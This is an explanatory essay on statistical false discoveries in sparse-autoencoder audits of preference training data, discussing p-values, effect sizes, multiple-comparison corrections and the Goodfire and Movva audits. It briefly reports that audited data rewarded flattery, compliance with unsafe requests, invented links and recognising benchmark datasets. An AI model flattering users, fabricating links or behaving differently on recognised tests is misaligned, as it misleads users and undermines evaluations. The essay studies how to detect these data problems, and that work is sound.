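# False discoveries when auditing training data with thousands of automatically labelled features

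## How a feature-based audit works and what it claims

A feature-based audit inspects the data that developers use to train language models. The auditor runs each text through a model, records which of several thousand internal features are active on it, and lists the features whose activity differs between two parts of the data. Another language model has written a short description of each feature, so the list reads like a summary of how the two parts differ, for example that one contains more bullet points or fewer refusals. Developers want this list before they train because training can instil unintended habits and nobody can read several hundred thousand texts.

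In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) describe an audit by the company Goodfire that used about 65,000 features to search 259,842 pairs of responses. The pairs came from Dolci, an open dataset that the research institute Ai2 used to train its Olmo 3 models. Among other things, the audit found examples that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests.

### Preference pairs

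A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. The marks usually come from people who compared the responses, but a language model can also compare them.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a training method that makes the chosen response more probable and the rejected response less probable, relative to a frozen copy of the starting model. Pairs that the model ranks incorrectly count for more in each update, and a penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from the copy.

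A preference label does not record why the annotator chose a response. An annotator may have picked a response because it was correct, but if the correct responses in a dataset also tend to be longer or more flattering, DPO pushes the model towards length and flattery as well. The audit is meant to identify these unintended effects before training.

### From a text to a list of features

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer of the model, every token has a long list of numbers called activations. A single entry in that list seldom has a clear meaning, because it can respond to several unrelated kinds of text.

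A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites this list in more readable units. It has two halves. The encoder takes the activations x and computes a value for each feature i:

f_i(x) = max(0, w_i · x + b_i)

Each feature has its own weights w_i and offset b_i, and any negative result is set to zero. The decoder then approximates x by adding up the features' fixed directions, each scaled by f_i(x). Training penalises both reconstruction error and feature activity, so most features end up inactive on most tokens. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, and on average fewer than 300 features were active on a given token. One feature responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge.

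The SAE that Bhalla and colleagues used accounted for 83% of the variance in the model's activations on Dolci. The audit cannot detect a difference between chosen and rejected responses that lies in the remaining 17%, whatever statistics are applied afterwards.

The model that reads the data can be different from the one that will be trained on it. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, use one "reader" model for texts from any source. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a plain-language account of the Dolci audit, argues for using the model that developers are about to train, on the grounds that training will strengthen or weaken that model's own concepts. This matters only if the auditor wants to predict the effects of training, since any good reader model can be used to describe the data.

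The auditor next pools each feature's activations, combining hundreds of token values into one, because the mark applies to the whole response. Jiang and colleagues take the highest activation in the text. Bhalla and colleagues compute both that maximum and the firing frequency, which is the share of tokens on which the feature is active. Carlson (2025), in *Making Interpretable Discoveries from Unstructured Data*, records only whether the feature is active on any token, because nobody yet understands well what activation strength measures.

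These choices can give different results for the same text. If a feature is strongly active on just one token of a 200-token response, its maximum is high and Carlson's yes-or-no value is "yes". But its firing frequency is 0.5%, below the 1% threshold that Bhalla and colleagues apply in their main test, so that test would count the feature as absent. An auditor would use the maximum to look for a single telltale phrase and the frequency to look for a tone that runs through the whole reply.

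Finally, each feature needs a name. Auditors can't label 65,000 features by hand, so they give a language model some texts on which a feature is active and ask what the texts have in common. Jiang and colleagues show the model ten active and ten inactive phrases, chosen at random. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) uses five preference pairs with large values of the feature. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) uses 40 snippets of 32 tokens each and estimates the cost at $200 per million features.

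Paulo and colleagues found that using only a feature's strongest examples, which look the cleanest, often produces clear labels that fit those examples but miss the rest of what the feature responds to. Even the Golden Gate Bridge feature is weakly active on similar bridges and other tourist sights.

### One pair becomes one row

Suppose an audit covers a dataset of 10,000 preference pairs. In one pair, the prompt is a question about why bread goes stale faster in the fridge. The chosen response begins "Great question!" and then explains that cold makes starch crystallise faster. The rejected response gives the same explanation without the opening.

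The auditor runs both responses through the reader model and its SAE. Feature 3518 has an activation of 2.1 on "Great", 3.4 on "question", 1.2 on the exclamation mark, and 0 on every other token. Its maximum is 3.4 in the chosen response and 0 in the rejected one. Yes-or-no pooling converts these values to 1 and 0, so the pair contributes a difference of +1. A language model has labelled the feature "praise for the user's question", based on the texts on which it is most active.

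The auditor repeats this for all 10,000 pairs. In 8,620 of them neither response contains the feature, and in 280 both do. That leaves 1,100 pairs in which the feature separates the two responses: 620 times it appears only in the chosen response, and 480 times only in the rejected one. Overall, 9.0% of chosen responses contain it, against 7.6% of rejected responses. The audit prints one row:

| Feature | Label | Chosen minus rejected | p-value |
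|---|---|---|---|
| 3518 | praise for the user's question | +1.4 percentage points | 0.00003 |

The *null hypothesis* for this row is that the marks have nothing to do with feature 3518. If so, the feature would be as likely to land on the chosen side as on the rejected side in each of the 1,100 pairs. The expected count would then be 550 on each side, with a standard deviation of about 17. The actual count of 620 is more than four standard deviations above that.

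The *p-value* is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as lopsided as this one in either direction. Here it is about 0.00003. (Audits that keep the strength of activations use a different calculation, such as Welch's statistic, which divides the difference between two averages by its standard error, but the logic is the same.)

A p-value alone cannot give the probability that the null hypothesis is true, as Hirschauer, Grüner and colleagues (2020) stress in *Can p-values be meaningfully interpreted without random sampling?*, but people often read it as that probability. The error is serious in an audit, where a search through 65,000 features would produce about two rows this extreme even if the marks had nothing to do with any feature.

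The *effect size* is how big the difference is, as opposed to how surprising it is. In this row it is 1.4 percentage points. To compare features on different scales, researchers often use Cohen's d, the difference divided by the standard deviation. For feature 3518, the standard deviation of the pair-by-pair differences is 0.33, so d is 0.014 divided by 0.33, or about 0.04, far below the 0.2 conventionally called small.

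The same effect size gives a smaller p-value in a larger dataset. With ten times as many pairs in the same proportions, the p-value would drop to around 10⁻⁴⁰, but the difference would still be 1.4 points. Bhalla and colleagues rank their findings by effect size by default because, in a very large group of examples, even a practically trivial difference yields a large test statistic.

*Power* is the probability that a test detects a difference that exists. If chosen responses really contain the feature 1.4 points more often, and the auditor reports any feature with a p-value below 0.05, the power is about 99% with 10,000 pairs but only about 27% with 1,000. The smaller audit would miss the difference nearly three times out of four, so finding no difference in a small audit is weak evidence that the data are clean.

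### Three claims in one row

A developer who reads the row for feature 3518 will probably conclude that the data reward flattery and that the trained model will flatter more. That conclusion combines three claims, any of which can be false while the other two are true. The *difference claim* is that the feature's activity really goes with the marks. The *label claim* is that "praise for the user's question" correctly describes what differs. The *training-effect claim* is that training on these pairs will change the model accordingly. The p-value of 0.00003 bears only on the difference claim.

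The difference claim can be false even when the label is accurate and the developer's forecast comes true. In the invented case, annotators might have been indifferent to praise, and feature 3518 might be one of the false positives that a search of 65,000 features produces by chance. The trained model could still praise users more, because the chosen responses are warmer in other respects and praise tends to accompany warmth. Deleting the "Great question!" pairs would then do little to stop it. Spillover of this kind seems to be common. When Bhalla and colleagues removed the examples behind one unwanted sort of fan fiction, DPO still amplified it somewhat, and they suspect that related examples elsewhere in the data were responsible.

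The label claim fails in a different way. Feature 3518 may be active on any chirpy opening with an exclamation mark, such as "Happy to help!" or "Sure thing!", while the few texts given to the labelling model all happened to praise the question. In that case, the difference is real, and after training the feature is more active in the model's replies, as the audit predicted. But the developer, who trusted the label and filtered out praise, has left most of the cause in place, and an evaluation for flattery might show no effect.

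Training may not change a model's behaviour even when the data differ and the label is right. The model may already praise nearly every question, leaving little room for an increase. There may also be too few relevant pairs. Some of the prompt groups that Bhalla and colleagues examined made up only about 0.1% of the data, which they thought was too little to change the model's behaviour noticeably.

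Goodfire's team had a milder version of the problem. They expected DPO on Dolci to raise sycophancy overall, but the overall effect in evaluations was roughly neutral. Sycophancy had risen only in replies to pseudo-profound questions about physics.

Each claim requires different evidence. Statistics on the pairs can support the difference claim. Testing the label claim requires checking the description against texts that were not used to write it. Movva and colleagues have a language model judge up to 300 further pairs using only the description, and they keep the feature only if those judgements track its activity. Testing the training-effect claim requires a training run.

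### Testing a dataset that the auditor holds in full

The p-value in the table is odd because statistical tests usually use a sample to learn about a larger population, as when a pollster interviews 1,000 voters to learn about millions. The auditor of feature 3518 has all 10,000 pairs in the dataset. Chosen responses contain the feature 1.4 points more often than rejected ones, and as a description of that dataset, this figure has no sampling error.

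Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in *Sampling-based vs. Design-based Uncertainty in Regression Analysis*, make the same point about records of all 50 American states or of every visit to a website. If an analyst wants to know how two groups in such records differ, the answer is certain and its standard error should be zero. The textbook formula agrees, provided one uses the complete version. For the average of a random sample of n items from a population of N, with variance s², the standard error is

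√[(1 − n/N) · s²/n]

When the sample is the whole population, n equals N and the expression is zero. Hirschauer and colleagues conclude that full-population data leave "neither need nor room for statistical inference".

They are right about the description of the dataset. But an auditor may want to know more than that, probably one of two things.

One question is whether the difference would recur in fresh data from the same process. Movva and colleagues describe this process for preference data as one in which a prompt arrives, two responses are generated, and someone marks one as better. Running the process again would yield different pairs, so on this view the 10,000 pairs are a sample from all the pairs it could produce. Gelman (2009), in *How does statistical analysis differ when analyzing the entire population*, similarly advises a researcher with a complete set of legal cases to treat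 them as a sample from a larger population that includes future cases. Carlson's method likewise assumes that the texts are independent draws from a "superpopulation".

Hirschauer and colleagues object that such a population exists only in the analyst's imagination. How much this matters depends on the dataset. If a developer can order another 10,000 pairs from the same annotators with the same instructions, the larger population is about as real as any in statistics. The objection is stronger for a dataset assembled once from sources that no longer exist, because it is hard to say what "the same process" would mean.

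The auditor could also ask whether the difference would arise if someone had assigned the marks at random. For this question, the auditor keeps all the prompts and responses fixed and imagines a coin toss for each pair to decide which response counts as chosen. Economists call this a design-based approach. *Recent Developments in Inference* (2021) traces it to the statisticians Neyman and Fisher in the 1920s and 1930s, and explains that it allows for uncertainty even when the analyst has observed the whole population, because the assignment could have turned out differently.

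*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) includes a control training run that implements this null hypothesis. The researchers ran DPO on 5,000 preference pairs after swapping the chosen and rejected marks in each pair with a probability of 50%, which removed the preference but left the texts unchanged. An auditor can make the same random swaps several thousand times without training a model, recompute the difference for feature 3518 each time, and count how often it reaches 1.4 points.

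A randomised experiment assigns treatments by chance, but here annotators assigned the marks by reading and judging the responses. An auditor who rejects the null hypothesis can therefore conclude that the marks are associated with the feature or with something that accompanies it, such as length, but not that annotators liked being told their question was great. Movva and colleagues make the same point about their own findings, and add that a model can learn a feature even if it did not cause people's choices.

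For feature 3518, the two approaches give nearly the same standard error, about 0.33 percentage points, and so nearly the same p-value. This is convenient, but it also lets auditors compute the p-value without deciding what they are testing. That decision depends on what they plan to do.

A developer who is about to train on exactly these 10,000 pairs should look first at the difference itself. DPO uses the chosen and rejected marks as they stand, so an imbalance that arose by luck enters the training update in the same way as one that reflects the annotators' taste. This is true even when the p-value is large. Suppose a rarer feature separates the responses in only ten pairs, and eight of those favour the chosen response. The p-value is 0.11, so most audits would discard the finding, but the model will still train on all ten pairs. The p-value also can't show whether ten pairs can change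 the model's behaviour, which is the subject of the training-effect claim.

The random-marks test matters when the developer wants to explain the imbalance, for instance before rewriting the annotators' instructions to discourage rewarding praise. If random marks would often produce a gap as large as the one in the data, the annotators' behaviour may not need correcting.

Whether a pattern recurs in fresh data matters for any decision that goes beyond the current dataset, such as whether to buy more pairs from the same supplier, apply today's filter to next month's data, or publish a statement about what people prefer. It also matters when an auditor saves money by running only part of a dataset through the SAE, in which case the fresh data is the rest of the file. With 10,000 pairs drawn at random from 260,000, the complete formula gives a standard error only about 2% smaller, so the ordinary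 sampling test applies almost unchanged.

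## What published audits test and how they choose their findings

An auditor who reports feature 3518 has picked its row from a table of 65,000. How strongly that row's p-value supports the finding depends on how many rows the auditor could have picked and on the rule for picking. Published audits produce similar-looking lists, but they differ greatly in the number of candidates and the selection rule.

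### Thirty-two features and two corrected tests

Movva and colleagues keep the number of candidates small by training a separate SAE with only 32 features for each dataset. Each SAE's input is the difference between the embeddings of the two responses in a pair, where an embedding is a list of 1,536 numbers that summarises a response's meaning. About four features are active on a typical pair. A feature's value is positive when response A has more of it and negative when response B does.

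The SAE never sees which response the annotator chose, so the 32 candidates can't favour features that happen to go with the marks. The marks come in only at the last step, when the researchers fit a logistic regression for each feature j:

Pr(A is chosen) = σ(α + β_j · z_j + γ · ℓ)

Here z_j is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in word count, and σ turns any number into a probability. If β_j is zero, the feature doesn't help predict the choice once length is known. The researchers control for length because annotators in many datasets favour longer answers, and they would otherwise attribute that preference to a feature such as "gives detailed explanations".

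Every feature has to pass two tests. The first, for the label claim, checks that a language model's judgements from the label alone correlate with the feature's activity. The second, for the difference claim, checks that β_j differs from zero. Both use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. Across seven datasets, 160 of 224 labels passed, and 98 of those features predicted people's choices. On LMArena, a website where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers, 22 labels passed, and seven of those features had p-values below the corrected threshold of 0.05/22, or about 0.0023.

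If the p-values are accurate, this rule produces on average at most 0.05 false difference claims per dataset, or 0.35 across all seven, so chance can explain very few of the 98. The label test is somewhat more lenient than it looks, because the researchers try five candidate labels per feature and keep the best, but correct for 32 tests rather than 160.

The number of hypotheses also grows when researchers ask more questions about the same data. Movva and colleagues test whether each of 31 features in the Community Alignment dataset matters more to some annotators than to others, by country, age, gender, education and politics. That makes 155 tests, but they correct for only 31. They list 17 differences. If the listed p-values are uncorrected, as their range suggests, six of these differences would miss the significance threshold for 155 tests.

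### What the 32 features revealed

Refusal has the strongest effect on LMArena. With length held constant, a response that refuses is 31 percentage points less likely to win. The researchers read the pairs with the largest values of this feature and found that most of the refusals were correct because the user had asked for something toxic. The winning response supplied it. In HH-RLHF, an older dataset for training helpful and harmless assistants, engaging with violent or illegal requests lowers the win rate by 14 points. A developer who mixes the two datasets therefore rewards and penalises much the same behaviour.

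To compare datasets directly, Movva and colleagues had a language model read 10,000 random pairs from each and decide which response better fitted a given label. They ran the same regression on these judgements. Flippant jokes help a response on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. An informal tone helps on LMArena, but in PRISM, a set of conversations about contentious topics, it has the largest negative effect of any feature compared. This test is useful because it does not use the SAE. It measures whether the concept *as worded* predicts people's choices, so it provides evidence on both the difference claim and the label claim.

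The features are informative even without the annotators' marks, because annotators can only express a preference about differences between the responses. PRISM draws its responses from 21 language models, and the responses differ mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment asks one model for four answers with "diverse values", which differ more in content, such as luxury versus budget travel.

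In Community Alignment, responses that emphasise environmental sustainability are 34 points less likely to win. Annotators seem to dislike the emphasis when it is irrelevant. In one pair, someone asks for an elegant outfit for a formal event, and the losing response opens by saying that sustainability should be at the forefront of fashion choices. A reader could easily mistake the result for hostility to environmentalism, although 75% of the annotators describe themselves as centrist or left-leaning. Correcting for multiple tests does not prevent this mistake, because the difference is real and the label is accurate. The researchers worry that a model trained on these pairs might learn to avoid sustainability even where it *is* relevant.

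Some annotators in Community Alignment also explained in writing why they preferred a response, and these explanations were not given to the SAE. In 5,000 pairs, a language model judged that 60% of the explanations mentioned at least one of the four most active features, compared with 33% for four inactive features picked at random. So the features do track reasons that people give, though the judge evidently accepted loose matches.

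### Goodfire's search through 416,768 combinations

Bhalla and colleagues start from a far larger dictionary and look more specifically for a concept that the marks favour or disfavour within one part of the dataset. One example is refusals in replies to unsafe requests.

The researchers first merge their roughly 65,000 features into 814 feature groups, each made up of features that tend to be active on the same texts. They then sort the preference pairs into 512 data groups according to which concepts appear in *either* response. This sorting deliberately ignores the marks, because grouping pairs by which side a concept fell on would have guaranteed an imbalance within the groups. They also set aside 12,993 pairs on which the SAE was barely active, leaving 246,849.

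Each pair gets a score u for each feature group. A feature counts +1 if it is active on more than 1% of tokens in the chosen response only, −1 if this is true of the rejected response only, and 0 otherwise. The score is the average over the features in the group. For each combination of a data group and a feature group, the researchers then compute

Δ = (average u inside the data group) − (average u in all other pairs)

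and the matching Welch statistic, a z-score (a count of standard errors).

They compare the average inside a data group with the average outside it, rather than with zero, because chosen responses may be longer throughout the dataset and so contain slightly more of every feature. Subtracting the outside average removes that shared baseline. It doesn't correct for a length gap that is unusually wide in one group, though the word-count term used by Movva and colleagues would at least partly do so.

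Because Δ compares the average u inside a group of prompts with the average outside it, Δ can be positive even when the rejected responses in that group show more of the feature. Suppose u for flattery averages −0.01 among physics questions and −0.04 elsewhere. Then Δ is +0.03, and Goodfire's viewer lists the combination as leaning towards the chosen responses. But within the physics questions the *rejected* responses are more flattering, so DPO on those pairs would, if anything, discourage flattery. A developer should check the average inside the group as well as Δ before removing anything.

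With 814 feature groups and 512 data groups, there are 416,768 combinations. The viewer applies three default filters to them:

- The feature group must contain at least 10 features.
- The data group must contain at least 25 pairs. (The smallest has 28, so this removes nothing.)
- Δ must have the same sign in the even-numbered and the odd-numbered rows of the dataset.

It then ranks what remains by the smaller of the two half-sample effects. Users can instead rank by the full effect, Cohen's d or the z-score.

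The paper and its appendices set no p-value threshold and describe no correction for the number of combinations, although the introduction presents a pipeline for "Isolating Statistically Significant Concepts". In the appendix, the researchers more modestly call each row a candidate hypothesis and warn that the z-scores may overstate the evidence because the calculation treats examples as independent. They also set no threshold for accepting the label claim. They use automatic labels to navigate the viewer and check promising ones by reading examples.

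The audit's most memorable findings came from a different view of the data, which starts from prompts. They were fan fiction about flatulence and dying fish, flattery in reply to odd physics questions, invented links on sensitive topics, and training in how to recognise benchmark datasets. For this view, the researchers group the prompt features, select the examples that express a prompt group most strongly, and check whether the shift from rejected to chosen response differs in those examples. They group response features whose chosen-minus-rejected differences vary together. This grouping depends only slightly on which response is marked as chosen, because swapping the marks on a pair reverses all its differences at once, so features that varied together still do.

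The paper doesn't say how many groups this view contained, so a reader can't work out how many combinations the four findings came from. It also describes no same-sign check for this view. People selected the findings for being odd, and the paper introduces its examples as "some of the most interesting and egregious results". The researchers later tested all four behaviours in trained models, and the evidence for the behaviours comes from those tests rather than from the search.

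Goodfire has a commercial interest in the method. It is building the method into Silico, its platform for model developers, and its post ends with an invitation to sign up for early access. Goodfire writes in the post that a language model reading the dataset has to guess what training will teach, "whereas we can measure it directly", which is a much stronger claim than it makes about any single row in the appendix. Goodfire is open about failures, though, and reports that it could only partly remove the invented links and the physics flattery.

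### What a same-sign check achieves

Bhalla and colleagues describe the comparison of even and odd rows as a way "to filter out effects that do not replicate", but it filters out very few of the findings that an auditor is likely to report.

Take a combination with no real effect, and call its z-scores in the two halves z₁ and z₂. If the halves are independent and equally large, the z-score in the full data is

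s = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

The disagreement between the halves can be measured on the same scale:

d = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

Both s and d follow the standard normal distribution, and they are independent of each other. The halves agree in sign exactly when |d| is smaller than |s|. Given s, the probability of agreement is therefore

2Φ(|s|) − 1

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. This is simply one minus the two-sided p-value.

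Averaged over all null combinations, the probability of passing the same-sign check is 50%, the same as the chance that two coin tosses match. But it rises to 68% at s = 1, 95% at s = 2 and 99.7% at s = 3. If none of the 416,768 combinations had a real effect, about 1,125 would still have z-scores beyond 3 in either direction, and the check would remove only one or two of them. It would also remove roughly half of all the combinations, but nearly all of those would come from the bottom of the list, which nobody was going to examine anyway.

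Once the z-score is known, the check can't separate real effects from null ones. A real effect that is equally strong in both halves cancels out of z₁ − z₂, so d has the same distribution as when there is no effect, and real and false findings with the same s pass equally often.

The check could still catch an effect that comes from a few extreme pairs in one half. Splitting by alternate rows makes the check less likely to catch it, because if neighbouring rows share a template or source, the same quirk ends up in both halves.

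### Ranking by effect size changes the picture

All this assumes that the auditor ranks by z-score, but Goodfire ranks by raw effect by default. Raw effects are noisier in small data groups. Dolci's groups range from 28 to 2,025 pairs, with a median of 401, so if u is equally variable in every group, the standard error is about 8.5 times as large in the smallest group as in the largest. Small groups can therefore reach the top of the list with low z-scores, where the same-sign check does remove some findings.

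Goodfire's use of the smaller of the two half-sample effects does more to limit false discoveries. A combination with no real effect can rank highly only if chance produces a large effect in the same direction in both halves.

Suppose u has a standard deviation of 0.1 and an auditor reads every row with an effect of at least 0.02. The table shows how many of the 814 feature groups would qualify by chance in a single data group if there were no real effects.

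| Pairs in the data group | Full effect of at least 0.02 | Same, and halves agree in sign | Both halves at least 0.02, same sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 236 | 202 | 84 |
| 100 | 37 | 36 | 10 |
| 401 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

In the smallest group, requiring agreement in sign removes about one in seven false rows. Ranking by the smaller half removes nearly two in three, which still leaves 84 false rows from that one group. In a group of median size, the problem disappears without any check.

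This matters more the further down the list the auditor reads. If the strongest real effects are around 0.1, chance will almost never produce effects that large, even in a group of 28 pairs, so the top of the list should be reliable. Further down, false rows from small groups would mix with real but modest effects from large ones. Sorting by z-score would push the noisy rows down, but it would also favour trivial differences in very large groups. An auditor could avoid both problems by setting a minimum z-score and then ranking by effect size.

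### Choosing on one part of the data and testing on another

Splitting the data is more useful when one part is used to generate hypotheses and the other to test them. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (2025), an earlier paper by Movva, Peng and colleagues, introduced HypotheSAEs, a method for explaining an outcome such as clicks on headlines. It uses an SAE to find features that predict the outcome, turns their labels into hypotheses, and tests them on held-out texts.

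The auditor can search the whole dictionary in the first part of the data, then correct the final test in the second part only for the hypotheses carried forward. A null feature has a 5% chance of reaching p < 0.05 in the second part, however strong it looked in the first. If the auditor required only the same sign in the second part, the chance of passing would be 50%. If the auditor had instead ranked z-scores in all the data before checking the signs, as in the last calculation, a null feature with a z-score of 3 would have an over 99% chance of passing.

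HypotheSAEs also uses a language model to check whether each hypothesis applies to a text, instead of relying on the feature's activity. This therefore tends to filter out bad labels as well as differences that arose by chance.

Other methods rely mainly on ranking. Jiang and colleagues compare two datasets by finding the features whose frequency differs most between them, then use a language model to describe what those features have in common. *SAFER* (2025) applies an SAE to a reward model, a model trained to predict which response people prefer, and scores features by how differently they respond to chosen and rejected answers. In such rankings, every feature in the dictionary remains a hypothesis. The top entries may well be real, but their rank doesn't give the probability that they are.

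### Small and large dictionaries

The simplest way to reduce false discoveries is to test fewer features. Feature 3518's p-value of 0.00003 would pass the Bonferroni threshold for 32 tests (0.0016) but not the one for 65,000 tests (about 0.0000008).

Movva and colleagues chose 32 features because they found that larger dictionaries barely improved predictions of people's choices and mostly added redundant features that were harder to interpret. They say that more varied datasets may need more features.

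But a small dictionary leaves things out. The 32 features recover 93% of a reward model's improvement over guessing on LMArena, but only 30% on HH-RLHF. This is partly a limit of the embeddings, since a classifier that uses all 1,536 numbers in each embedding reaches only about half of the reward model's improvement on HH-RLHF. The audit still misses much of what drives the choices in that dataset, and an auditor who sees a short, well-tested list could easily mistake it for a complete one.

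A much wider search needs only moderately more data. With 32 tests, a finding needs a z-score of about 3.2 to pass the Bonferroni threshold, and with 416,768 tests it needs about 5.3. The larger search tests 13,000 times as many hypotheses but requires only about 2.3 times as many pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting the same effect. That increase is manageable for a concept that appears throughout a dataset of 260,000 pairs, but an auditor can't easily find 2.3 times as many examples of a concept that occurs in a few hundred pairs.

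Merging features, as Bhalla and colleagues do, works well when all the features in a group show a similar difference, but it can hide a difference in a single feature. If feature 3518 belonged to a group of 20 and the other 19 showed no difference, its gap of 1.4 percentage points would shrink to 0.07 in the group's average.

A large dictionary can isolate a small group of prompts, as Goodfire's search did with those behind the fish stories, which made up about 0.3% of Dolci. Movva and colleagues print a similar prompt from LMArena among the strongest examples of its anti-refusal feature. It requests a script about a character's flatulence, which one model refused to write and another wrote. With 32 features, that request falls under "refuses user's request", together with everything else a model declined to write. The label is accurate and the difference passed a strict test, but a developer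 would have to read the examples to learn that such scripts were in the data.

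## Counting false discoveries across thousands of tests

Brain-imaging researchers ran searches this large long before anyone audited training data with SAEs. A scanner divides the brain into thousands of small cubes called voxels, and the analyst tests each voxel for a response to a task. Bennett, Baird and colleagues scanned a dead fish to show how such a search can go wrong, and described the experiment in *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009).

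The researchers showed the salmon 15 photographs of people in social situations, each for ten seconds followed by twelve seconds of rest, and asked it what emotion the person was feeling. They then compared the signal in each of 8,064 voxels during the photographs and during rest. At a threshold of p < 0.001, with no correction for the number of tests, 16 voxels appeared to respond, some of them in a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity. When they applied standard corrections, no voxels remained, even at a relaxed threshold of 0.25.

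At a threshold of 0.001, 8,064 tests produce about eight p-values that small by chance. The salmon had 16, perhaps because neighbouring voxels share noise, so false positives tend to cluster. An audit of 65,000 features at the same threshold would produce about 65. Nobody took the salmon's 16 voxels seriously because everyone knew the fish was dead, but a false discovery in an audit is harder to recognise because it comes with a plausible label, such as "praise for the user's question".

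### How many discoveries are false

Suppose an audit tests 20,000 features, of which 200 really differ between chosen and rejected responses. The auditor reports every feature with p < 0.05. The test has 80% power, so it detects 160 of the 200 real differences. But 5% of the other 19,800 features also pass, which adds 990 false discoveries. The auditor's list has 1,150 features, and 86% of them are false discoveries.

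That 86% is the *false discovery proportion* (FDP), the share of reported discoveries that are false. If r is the share of tested features that really differ and α is the threshold, the expected counts give

FDP ≈ (1 − r)α / [(1 − r)α + r × power]

The result depends heavily on r, as the next table shows for 20,000 features with the same threshold and power.

| Real differences | True discoveries | False discoveries | Share false |
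|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 999 | 98% |
| 200 | 160 | 990 | 86% |
| 2,000 | 1,600 | 900 | 36% |
| 10,000 | 8,000 | 500 | 6% |

Lang (2023), in *How Credible is the Credibility Revolution?*, raises the same issue in economics. When a well-run experiment shows a significant effect, economists usually conclude that the null hypothesis is unlikely to be true. How often they are right depends on what proportion of the null hypotheses they test are true.

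An auditor doesn't know r, but can count how many features pass. At most about 5% of all features should be false discoveries, so the share of false discoveries among the features that passed is at most about 5% divided by the percentage that passed. In the invented audit, 5.75% passed, which gives a bound of 87%.

This calculation can also suggest that most findings are true. *Most claimed statistical findings in cross-sectional return predictability are likely true* (2022) examines research on which company characteristics predict share returns, a field that has tried so many characteristics that it could produce many flukes. In data-mining studies, at least one in five accounting ratios has a t-statistic (an estimate divided by its standard error) above 2. Dividing the 5% expected by chance by this 20% gives a false discovery rate of at most 25%, a bound supported by eight of the nine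 studies the paper examines. A tighter bound lowers the maximum to 9%.

A feature-based audit could resemble either case. If chosen responses are longer throughout a dataset, thousands of features may really differ slightly, and most discoveries will be true, though not very informative. A search for unusual behaviour in a few hundred prompts may be much closer to the 98% row.

### Bonferroni and Holm

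The *family-wise error rate* (FWER) is the probability of making at least one false discovery in a set of tests. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About Multiple Comparisons*, a guide for researchers who run experiments, gives an example with three independent tests of true null hypotheses at a threshold of 0.05. The FWER is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. With 100 such tests, it's over 99%.

Movva and colleagues controlled the FWER with the Bonferroni correction, which tests each of m hypotheses at a threshold of α/m. Suppose m₀ of the null hypotheses are true. Each of these has a probability of at most α/m of producing a false discovery. The probability of at least one false discovery can't exceed the sum of these probabilities, which is at most m₀ × α/m and therefore at most α. This argument makes no assumption about how the tests are related, so it holds even if many features measure nearly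 the same thing.

Sture Holm improved on the Bonferroni correction in 1979 with a method that gives the same guarantee and never yields fewer discoveries. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

Holm's thresholds get looser, but the guarantee still holds. When the method makes its first false discovery, everything it accepted before that was a real difference. There are only m − m₀ real differences, so at least m₀ hypotheses remain, and the threshold is at most α/m₀. A false discovery therefore requires at least one of the m₀ true null hypotheses to have a p-value below α/m₀, and by Bonferroni's argument the probability of that is at most α.

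Either method reduces false discoveries but also makes the audit miss many real differences. In the invented audit, 80% power at the 5% threshold means that a real difference has an average z-score of about 2.8. Under Bonferroni, a difference needs a z-score of about 4.7 to count as a discovery. If all the real differences are equally strong, the audit will then find only about six of the 200.

### A survey experiment with 12,005 features

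Carlson developed a less strict alternative and tried it on a survey experiment by Bursztyn and colleagues. Participants read a tweet by someone who had joined a campaign against defunding the police. In one version, the person had joined after reading an article with evidence for the campaign's position, and in the other, before reading it. Participants then wrote why they thought the person had joined. Bursztyn and colleagues had ranked phrases by how unevenly the two groups used them, and had found that the first group mentioned the article and its evidence more.

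Carlson ran the 1,033 responses through Google's small model Gemma 2 2B and an SAE, and tested 12,005 features that were active somewhere in the data. The null hypothesis for each feature was that the version of the tweet did not affect how often the feature appeared. Because the researchers had assigned the versions at random, any real difference was caused by the version of the tweet.

An uncorrected threshold of 0.05 would let through about 600 features by chance. With FWER control at 5%, Carlson made two discoveries, with increases of 13.2 and 13.4 percentage points. Both features concern references to articles, which the original study had already noticed. (Bonferroni gives the same count. Its threshold corresponds to a t-statistic of about 4.60, and the third-strongest feature has 4.29. Holm's threshold for that feature is almost identical.)

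### Allowing a few false discoveries

Carlson considers this too conservative for a method meant to find new things, and instead controls the *k-FWER*, the probability of making k or more false discoveries. With k = 5 and α = 5%, the auditor accepts up to four false discoveries but limits the probability of five or more to 5%.

The simplest way to keep the probability of k or more false discoveries at or below α is to test each of the m features at level kα/m. The expected number of false discoveries is then at most kα. Markov's inequality says the probability of k or more is at most the expected number divided by k, so it is at most α. For Carlson's data, this lowers the required t-statistic to about 4.26, which would yield only three discoveries.

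Carlson gets 11 by simulating how large the chance results are likely to be:

1. Subtract each feature's average from its values, so that no real difference remains.
2. Multiply every response's values by a random number drawn from a normal distribution, using the same number for all the features in that response. Features that tend to occur together then still do.
3. Recompute all 12,005 statistics and record the fifth largest, ignoring signs.
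4. Repeat this 10,000 times, and report every feature whose real t-statistic exceeds 95% of the recorded values.

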